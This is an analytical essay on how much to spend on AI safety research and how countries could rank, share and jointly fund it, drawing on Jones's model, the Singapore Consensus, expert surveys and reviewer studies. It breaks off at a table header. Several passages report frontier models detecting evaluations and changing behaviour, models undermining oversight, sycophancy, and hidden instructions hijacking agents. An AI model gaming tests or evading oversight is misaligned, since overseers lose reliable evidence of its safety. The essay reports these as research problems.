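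Opinions on the size of the risk vary widely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Evidence on how far research would reduce that risk is even scarcer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulated a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research early on. The chance of catastrophe fell from 25% to 14% in one version and from 75% to 51% in another. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety knowledge grows, which no experiment has tested at that scale.

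### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a society has *T* years to prepare for a single moment of danger. Each of its *N* people gives up some consumption and spends an amount *x* on reducing the risk of extinction, which is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones chooses α by assuming, in the baseline, that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk.

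The society should spend until the consumption it gives up is worth as much as the extra safety. If *s* is the share of income it spends, that happens when

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk at that level of spending, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. At $10 million per life, *V* is about 180. With a deliberately low η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

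Under the full baseline, the justified spending is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at baseline | | | 15.8% |
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| | | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
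| | | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| | | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| | | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 | 16.9% |
| | | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future people counted | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

The best budget is smaller when spending is very effective (12.5%) than when it is moderately effective (15.8%), because the society gets most of the available safety sooner. But if spending is ineffective enough, the best budget is zero.

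Under Jones's rule of thumb, a society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1. The first is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the second is the number of years, and the third is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the original risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3, so the society should spend nothing.

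To allow for uncertainty, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how effective spending is, which is a guess. Jones tries levels of effectiveness from nearly useless to nearly perfect but treats them all as equally likely, which strongly affects the average. The model also leaves out the time it takes to hire researchers before money can improve safety.

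The 15.8% of GDP is not a research budget, because some of that cost might be income lost by delaying a dangerous AI system. Jones takes the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, mostly through economic activity that people gave up.

A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that some health charities save a life for about $5,000, one 2,000th of the value Jones places on a life. The objection matters more to a donor choosing between malaria prevention and AI safety than to a finance ministry, which already uses the higher figure when deciding how much to spend on its own citizens' safety.

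In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing them, and that appealing to all future generations would demand sacrifices too extreme for a democratic government to adopt as policy. A country can therefore accept the case for more spending without accepting Bostrom's premise about future people.

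Impatient_Longtermist converted Jones's results into spending of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, some 3,000 to 15,000 times the 2024 estimate of world spending. The lower figure, 1% of American GDP, is about 50 to 190 times the estimated world spending for 2026. That gap is still very large, but it is smaller than the post's "more than 3 OOMs" (a factor of over 1,000).

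### How much of the gap is free-riding?

Everyone in Jones's model spends together, as Samuelson's condition requires, so the model contains no free-riding. Free-riding appears when the society is divided into ten equal countries. A country that acts alone pays the full cost of its research, but each percentage point of its GDP buys only a tenth as much safety. The rule of thumb then gives 0.3 instead of 3, and each country does best to spend nothing, even though together they should spend 15.8% of GDP.

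Governments could also spend nothing for reasons unrelated to free-riding:

- **Disbelief.** A government that puts the risk at 0.1% gets the same 0.3.
- **A short horizon.** If ministers count each year for 12% less than the year before, instead of Jones's 1%, the result is about 0.9.
- **Too few researchers.** If a shortage of people makes spending a fifth as effective, the result is 0.6.

A low budget alone is not enough to identify which of these causes is at work, and they can combine. In the earlier example of countries A to E, A funds 10 units of research alone, while the best total for the group is 20. Suppose all five governments believe the danger is half as serious as it is. A then funds 5 units, which leaves a gap of 15. If evidence corrected their beliefs first, the total would rise by 5, and a cost-sharing agreement would then add 10. If the agreement came first, it would add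 5, and the evidence would then add 10. There is therefore no single correct percentage for the share of the gap due to free-riding, which is a third or two-thirds depending on which problem is corrected first.

Recent history suggests that beliefs about AI strongly affect spending. The incentive to let others fund the work has hardly changed since 2024, but philanthropic spending has multiplied. Coefficient Giving attributes its own growth partly to experts expecting powerful AI sooner and partly to a wish to prepare the field for a wave of new donors. This evidence comes from people who already cared about the problem, so it doesn't show that governments would respond the same way.

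Competition is another rival explanation for the gap. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. If they are right, a common fund would close only part of the gap.

### Is money still the limit?

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than twice its total for 2024. It says staff time is the main constraint on its growth and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

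In May a member of its staff had made the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. According to that piece, dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but too few people could find and check the projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent for another year. Both pieces were written to recruit staff, which was a reason to stress the shortage, although an organization trying to exaggerate it would be unlikely to turn away good candidates.

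One reader, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was unconvinced and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker answered that a good organisation may lack money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on one funder, it may be waiting for a review that no one has time to do, or its next project may be useful but less so than others. Only the last reason is a shortage of money itself, because a larger budget would let the funder accept projects further down its list.

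The funding gap for small projects can be small. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new scheme hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the scheme's $1 million reached only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing in that round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them would have taken less than $2 million. A single funder committed $352 million in one month, so the shortage in this case was of people to connect the money with the projects.

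More money can also pay to train more people, though training takes time. BlueDot Impact, a charity that runs AI safety courses, has made 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. But organisations need months to hire and plan, and experienced managers are harder to produce than applicants. Coefficient Giving therefore argues that money today is worth more than the same sum in two years.

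None of this shows that the world spends as much as Jones's model would justify, because the field can be short of people at its present size and still be much too small. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) describes a coming wave of donations to many causes. Spending all $40 billion on AI safety in one year would amount to about 0.14% of American GDP.

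Computing power is limited differently inside the companies. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so lack of money does not explain why safety received only 6% of its research computing. In Gan's model, a laboratory can take computing power for safety from customers or from capability research. Only the second delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also makes customers wait longer for better services. If a company already has the money, a donation does not determine which option it chooses.

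Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that its figures would probably change if companies coordinated on pacing, which fits racing better than free-riding. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum share of each company's computing power for safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions, and would not have to decide what counts as safety. Having to publish would discourage companies from using the share to advance their own capabilities, and would turn more of their research into a public good.

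### Research that AI does itself

If AI systems can do safety research, a shortage of researchers matters less and money for computing matters more. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault without making the model much less capable.

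The agents' best methods worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

The comparison was not quite equal, because the researchers had only one attempt at submitting a method, whereas people normally test an idea and revise it. The result is still strong evidence that money for computing can now buy some kinds of alignment research without many more researchers. But the faults in this study could already be measured, and much exploratory work starts without a reliable score.

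*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some alignment questions are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research on them could look convincing while containing mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then trust a dangerous model because the research appeared to show that it was safe. More computing power could make this worse by producing results faster than anyone can check them.

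Automation therefore shifts the shortage towards good tests and people who can judge difficult research. It also speeds up the development of more capable AI. By August 2026, according to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. A fixed safety budget will buy more research as the agents improve, but it may also have to cover new dangers that arrive faster.

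## Choosing and ranking research priorities across countries

Some AI safety funders now have more money than their staff can allocate to projects, so a joint fund needs a way of choosing that several countries can accept. Governments and scientists usually begin with a list of topics. The best-known international lists came from two meetings in Singapore, and they are more useful for deciding which topics to include than which to fund first.

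### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore hosted the first meeting on 26 April 2025. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries attended. They produced the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which covers technical research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do a wide range of tasks) but not research on AI policy.

An eight-member planning committee, whose members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, wrote a draft for consultation. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other lists of research priorities, including those of Britain's institute, the American standards agency NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the final text was meant to collect the points they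 broadly agreed on.

A second meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, led to the Singapore AI safety institute's (AISI's) *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appeared in July. The contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Others worked for the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the European Union's AI Office and India's IT ministry. They all took part as individuals, so the document doesn't bind their employers.

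| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Contributors | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| In charge of the draft | Planning committee of 8 | Steering committee of 14 |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | Risk assessment, development, control, societal resilience |
| Additions | | Priorities for seven policy areas, and a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents |

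### Why three areas became four

The 2025 edition groups research by the point at which it reduces harm. Risk assessment estimates how likely and severe a harm is. Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring the system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. Engineers call this layered approach defence in depth, because each layer can catch some failures that the others miss.

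The 2025 edition covered societal resilience briefly in its chapter on control. The 2026 edition made it a fourth area because, as Singapore AISI explains, a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new area includes faster repair of vulnerable software, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and shared reporting of serious incidents. Much of this work does not require access to a frontier model, so countries without a large AI industry can contribute.

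The 2026 edition also names three priorities as critical because of the past year's events:

- **Preventing and withstanding misuse.** AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual abuse images have increased sharply. New models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.
- **Making open-weight models safer.** These models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can remove their safeguards.
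- **Testing and controlling models that undermine oversight.** Some models can tell when they are being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which makes the supervision itself harder for people to check.

For officials, the same document rearranges the research under seven policy areas. The table gives one example from each.

| Policy area | Example of a research priority |
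|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Filters that keep abuse material out of training data |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Trials of a model's effects on users, with gradual release |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
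| Open-weight models | Ways to remove dangerous knowledge permanently |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Checks on whether AI supervisors are themselves trustworthy |

### Evidence in one document, an agenda in the other

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and 29 national governments support, reviews what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The Consensus sets out what researchers should do next, and Singapore AISI describes it as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report.

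The Consensus builds on the 2026 Report's finding that some frontier models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. It adds an example from Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which concluded that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. It then lists possible solutions, such as removing the cues that reveal a test and designing evaluations that are harder to game.

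A research agenda that follows the evidence can favour harms that have already happened. The Report describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary but waiting for clear proof can leave a risk neglected. The Consensus partly avoids this by including loss of control, for which it has evidence of some of the necessary abilities but not of the event itself.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Expert Survey* that neither the Report nor the 2025 Consensus tried to rank research directions. The 2026 edition names three priorities but doesn't put them in order, and its summary and advice to policymakers contain no budget. The organisers originally aimed for more, as the official page for the first edition, Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calls for research areas that are "broadly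 agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". The Consensus mostly achieved the first part. A ranking would have been harder to agree on, because any topic placed near the bottom would have researchers who work on it.

### Asking experts to score topics

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to supply the missing ranking. They divided technical safety research into 105 topics and asked specialists to say how far they agreed with two statements about each, on a scale from 1 to 5:

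- **Importance:** solving the topic's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two average ratings gave each topic a score out of 25. These were the top five:

| Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
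|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

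The exact order of the topics means little because few people rated each one. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded, and their 546 assessments came to about five per topic. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked topic. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 19.8 and it would have ranked third. Agent monitoring's high rank is more convincing because nine people rated it.

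The choice of respondents probably also raised the scores. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published on the topics and asked them to rate the fields they knew. This makes sense for judging tractability, but people who have spent years on a problem are likely to think it important. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one topic both important and tractable, which could mean that good opportunities are plentiful or that researchers rate their own fields highly. Asking people from neighbouring fields to rate importance would help to distinguish between these explanations.

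Eight research topics scored high on importance but low on tractability. They involve either securing the computers and supply chains behind AI or understanding what happens inside a model. O'Brien and colleagues think these topics need larger, multi-year programmes. A single government or charity can easily pay for a $10 million project, so a joint international fund may add more by taking on work too large for any one of them.

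The survey didn't ask whether anyone would do the research without new money. It also closed in March 2025, before much of the growth in AI agents. A funder can reuse the method but should collect new answers.

### Agendas and open calls

A funder can skip the survey and publish its own agenda. This is quick, and the funder is willing to pay for the topics it lists. Several of the lists behind the 2025 Consensus were agendas of this kind, written by a government institute or a company for its own purposes. One organisation's agenda reflects its own worries and skills, which is a disadvantage for a group of countries. If several organisations publish agendas, comparing them can show which topics they have all left out.

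In an open call, researchers propose projects and other specialists review them. This can turn up ideas that no committee would have listed, but someone has to read all the applications. The grantmaking.ai scheme received 581 applications for $1 million in funding.

| Method | What it does well | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| International consensus | Finds topics that many countries accept | Rarely rejects anything | Drawing up the first list |
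| Expert survey | Produces comparable scores | Few raters per topic, often judging their own field | Estimating the chance of progress |
| Funder's agenda | Attaches money to a topic | One organisation's view | Large projects with a clear goal |
| Open call with peer review | Finds unexpected ideas | Takes time, and reviewers disagree | Choosing projects within a topic |

The methods work best together. Countries could take a list of topics from the Consensus, rank them using expert estimates, and then hold open calls on the highest-ranked ones.

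### How well can anyone judge a proposal?

Peer review is useful only if reviewers can recognise good proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they can in AI safety, as part of a study of whether AI models could do the same job. It also measured how often experienced researchers agree with one another, which makes it useful to funders.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

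Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected from guessing. After discussion, they agreed in 49% of all 353 comparisons, so discussion did not help by itself. It helped when researchers could also say which judgments they were sure about, as agreement reached 68% in the 65 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence.

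Researchers agreed more when the difference in quality was large. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and the estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%. A panel can therefore separate strong proposals from weak ones fairly well, but a funder shouldn't give much weight to a small difference in average scores.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and most of the others did no better than chance. Two of the faults that Baig and colleagues found would matter in a real grant competition:

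- **Order.** Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.
- **Matching the question.** Models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. In a competition, they might favour applicants who repeat the wording of the call.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance as reviewers, even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. AI agents have done much better at reducing faults that a benchmark can measure, because they can use the score to check whether an idea has worked.

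Readers raised two fair objections in the online discussion of *TASTE*. One was that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. *TASTE*'s author agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. The other objection came from a reader who calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion.

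A fund that spends hundreds of millions of dollars could easily afford to spend more time reviewing applications. If four people each spent an hour on every one of 581 applications, the work would take about 2,300 hours, or a little more than one person's working year. Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them.

A deeper problem is that nobody carried out the proposals. The test measures whether reviewers agree, and experts who agree can still be wrong. A fund could do better by recording its reviewers' predictions and comparing them with the research results a few years later, including results from a few proposals the reviewers rejected.

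In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six AI models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, using literature available in 2025. Experts compared proposals with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Good writing in an application is therefore becoming a weaker sign of a good project. Reviewers should score the planned method separately, before they score the proposal as a whole.

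### Ranking by what the money would change

A fund needs to know what its next payment would achieve, which is different from how important a topic is. Three estimates are enough for a first ranking:

1. **Value if solved:** how much harm a solution would prevent, compared with the other topics. The most valuable topic gets 100.
2. **Added chance of success:** how much another $100 million would raise the probability of a solution by a given date.
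3. **Additional share:** how much of that $100 million would pay for research that would not have been done otherwise.

The expected value of the grant is the product of the three factors. The numbers in this example are illustrative, but all three topics appear in the 2026 Consensus.

| Topic | Value if solved | Added chance per $100 million | Score before the last factor | Additional share | Final score |
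|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reliability | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Evaluation of models that detect tests | 80 | 6% | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Tamper-resistant open models | 60 | 5% | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

In the example, agent reliability falls from first to last because 90% of the grant would replace money that companies would have spent anyway. Companies already have a strong reason to work on reliability, since customers won't give important tasks to an agent that often makes mistakes. Singapore AISI describes reliability and security concerns as leading obstacles to the use of agents. Reliability would rank first only if at least 29% of the grant paid for work that companies would not have funded.

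Developers have more mixed incentives to build evaluations that models cannot recognise as tests. They want to know what their own models can do, but a better test may also reveal a problem that delays a release, and competitors can use the test for free. Tamper resistance has the highest additional share because a developer that gives its model away earns little from stopping others from modifying it.

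The ranking also depends on how broadly a fund defines each topic. Agent reliability includes some problems that no company has much reason to solve, such as failures when agents from different companies interact. If this narrower topic has a value of 50, an added chance of 8% and an additional share of 0.7, its score is 2.8, almost as high as evaluation's. O'Brien and colleagues found that research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly in their survey, so a fund that rejected all research on agents could miss useful work.

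The top-ranked topic should not receive all the money, because each further $100 million usually achieves less. Suppose a second $100 million would raise the chance of success by only 4 percentage points for evaluation and 3 for tamper resistance, giving scores of 1.9 and 1.4. A fund with $300 million should then give the first $100 million to evaluation (2.9), the second to tamper resistance (2.4) and the third to evaluation again (1.9), which would still leave nothing for agent reliability (1.0).

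### Getting usable estimates

Different people can make the three estimates. Specialists in a topic can best judge the chance of success, while people who study accidents, crime or public health may know more about the harm a solution would prevent. The additional share depends on other funders' budgets and companies' plans, which researchers may know little about.

Estimates of a research problem's value should account for whether anyone would use the solution. Singapore AISI notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If the developers who would adopt a new safeguard account for only half of the danger, solving the research problem achieves half of what it could.

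The panel should estimate each topic's chance of success both with and without the grant. A topic with a 70% chance of success may be a poor choice if the chance would have been 69% without the grant. The estimate should also match the size of the grant. Work on the eight difficult topics in O'Brien and colleagues' survey might make little progress with $10 million and a lot with $100 million, so dividing the estimate for $100 million by ten would give the wrong answer for $10 million.

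Real quantities also work better than ratings from 1 to 5. In the survey, two topics could both receive a 5 for importance even if one would prevent ten times as much harm as the other. Partly for this reason, the top five scores lie between 19.1 and 21.3, and readers can't tell from them whether the first topic is slightly or many times better than the fifth.

The estimates will still be rough, so a fund should check which of them could change the order. In the example, raising the added chance for tamper resistance from 5% to 6% would give it the same score as evaluation. The fund should therefore treat those two topics as tied and put more effort into finding out whether companies are already paying for agent reliability, since the answer moves that topic from one end of the table to the other.

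These scores measure only what a grant is expected to achieve, not whether rival countries can safely work on the topic together. Such collaboration will be unsafe on some topics with high scores.

### When the list includes everything

The policy section of the 2026 Consensus lists about 35 research priorities, plus five that apply to every policy area. Each may be worthwhile, but $350 million split equally among the 35 would give each $10 million, and O'Brien and colleagues' respondents expected that amount to produce little progress on eight of the topics they considered important.

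Lists of research priorities tend to grow long because adding a topic pleases the people who work on it, while removing one means arguing with them. One remedy is to give each participant an imaginary $100 million to divide among no more than five topics. The totals show which topics participants would support if they had to give up others, and the fund can publish the lowest-ranked topics as well as the highest.

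Some problems proposed as research priorities depend more on action by regulators and companies than on further research. Singapore AISI describes the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. Research can help make safeguards harder to remove, but setting standards and increasing adoption are mostly up to regulators and companies, and funding more studies could become an excuse for delay.

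### When everyone agrees because the wording is vague

A priority can win wide support because it leaves out the part people disagree about. The 2026 Consensus calls for agreed risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger at which a developer must act. Two governments can support this even if one would accept ten times as much risk as the other.

To prevent this, each priority should state a result that someone could check. "Safer open-weight models" could become "by the end of 2028, publish a method that stops independent testers with $100,000 worth of computing from restoring a model's deleted knowledge of dangerous pathogens." The numbers here are invented, but participants could dispute specific details like these. One might argue that a real attacker would have more money, and another that deleting the knowledge would ruin the model for medical research.

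The fund should publish those disagreements alongside the priority. In the TASTE study, some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one person had misread the proposal. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but a real disagreement about whether a technique would work may be worth an experiment.

### When countries fund the same work, or the same idea

A shared list of priorities can make duplication more likely. If five governments read that evaluation is the top priority and each starts a programme, they may build five versions of the same test. A register of planned projects, with budgets and start dates, would let each government see what the others intend to do before it commits money.

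The ranking should change as projects enter the register. Once another country has promised $100 million for evaluation, the next $100 million for evaluation counts as the second payment, which scored 1.9 in the example. Tamper resistance, which scored 2.4, then ranks first. Some repetition is still worth funding, because a safety test that only one laboratory has tried may not work elsewhere. The fund should label such projects as checks to show that the repetition is deliberate.

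Research projects can avoid duplicating each other and still lack variety. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, six of the ten highest-scoring topics involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. One reason is that O'Brien and colleagues asked about progress within two years, which favours tests over theory. They acknowledge that their definitions put slower research at a disadvantage. They also warn that, without a comparative ranking, funders may follow the most visible laboratories and neglect less publicised work that could achieve more.

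Averaging reviewers' scores narrows the range further. A proposal scored 5, 5, 1 and 1 averages 3, so it loses to one scored 4, 4, 3 and 3. The first may be a bad idea with two enthusiastic supporters, or it may be the only new approach in the competition. A fund could reserve a fifth of its budget for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supports and will defend in writing. Most of these projects would probably fail, but one success is enough to provide a best-shot good.

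Unusual proposals aren't necessarily promising. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The reserve should therefore pay for small first trials and offer more money if they succeed.

### When priorities suit the companies in the room

It makes sense for companies to help set priorities, because they know which problems appear in their most advanced models and because a safeguard they cannot use will not prevent much harm. But they also gain if public money pays for work they need for their products.

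AI companies can influence the Consensus in several ways. Three of the 13 additional lists used for the 2025 draft came from leading AI companies. In 2026 the steering committee included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and the companion report on agents used information from developers about their own practices. None of this shows that companies distorted the list, which includes topics that could be inconvenient for them, such as giving outside testers deeper access to models and reporting serious incidents.

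The ranking procedure already limits the danger, because research that a company would pay for itself gets a low additional share. Companies therefore have the most reason to exaggerate that share. They should supply evidence about their plans and spending, but people with no financial interest in the result should make the estimate. If a company refuses to disclose its plans, the fund can assume that the company would have done any research that clearly improves its products anyway.

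The fund can also recalculate the ranking leaving out each group of participants in turn. If agent reliability ranks near the top only when company employees' scores are included, the other members should find out why before they pay for it. The employees may know about a danger that others have missed, but if so, they should be able to describe it. The same check can show whether one country's researchers determined the result, although it cannot supply the views of countries that were never invited.

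## Deciding what rival countries can research together and share

The main obstacle to joint research between rivals is that some safety research tends to make AI systems more capable or to require capable systems, a problem called safety-capability entanglement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback made AI models safer and also turned them into products that people would pay for. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because text often continues that way. Training on people's ratings taught models to follow instructions and to decline some harmful requests. A rival that obtained the method early would have gained both the safety and the commercial benefits.

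Training can make a model much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safeguards, without necessarily making it more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites methods that have done this. A customer who never attempts a jailbreak may notice no difference.

Blomquist and colleagues divide safety work into two lists.

| Separable from capability | Entangled with capability |
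|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
| Testing protocols and frameworks for safety | Evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident plans and documentation standards | Reliability improvements |
| Tools for auditing and explaining AI behaviour | Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) |
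| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Evaluation appears on both lists. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is just as hard to place. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools could be separable, but warn that better interpretability might lead to riskier applications. The lists are therefore only a starting point, and a government still has to examine each project.

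The entangled list also combines two different problems. Sharing a reliability method may make a rival's systems more useful, which is a reason to hesitate. An evaluation that requires an advanced model may give the rival no new capability, but a country without such a model cannot use it.

### Measuring entanglement

Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks labelled "safety" measured anything different from general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the results of each test on a common scale. They then gave each model a single capability score:

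capability score = *w*₁ × result on test 1 + … + *w*₁₂ × result on test 12

They chose the weights *w* to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71% of it. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, adjusting the benchmarks so that a higher result always meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
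|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Quality of answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

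Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Where the correlation was negative, more capable models scored worse because they were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

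Sometimes the entanglement comes from the choice of measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of questions right and always reports 90% confidence, while a weak model gets 60% right and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure, adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the calibration error, where *p* is the share of correct answers. That adds 0.09 for the strong model and 0.24 for the weak one. Lower scores are better, so the strong model looks safer only because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy in chat models had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

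These figures are dated, because the most capable models in the study, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far behind those of 2026, and correlations can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues note that some older robustness tests may once have measured a distinct property but had become almost indistinguishable from tests of general ability.

The study also compared benchmarks across models, so it doesn't show what a particular safety method would do for a rival. A fund can test that by requiring applicants to apply the method to one model and report the model's safety and capability results before and after. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such comparisons when nobody enforces them, but a fund can make them a condition of payment.

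### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked beyond entanglement. The 22 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, identified four risks of working with a rival:

- The work could make the world's most advanced AI more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the work.
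- It could expose secrets about something else, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in jointly written software.

They then considered these risks in four areas of research: verification, protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (such as shared computers and software) and evaluations. Verification here covers claims about computers, such as how much computing power a developer used, as well as claims about AI systems.

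| Area | More capable frontier AI | Rival gains more | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
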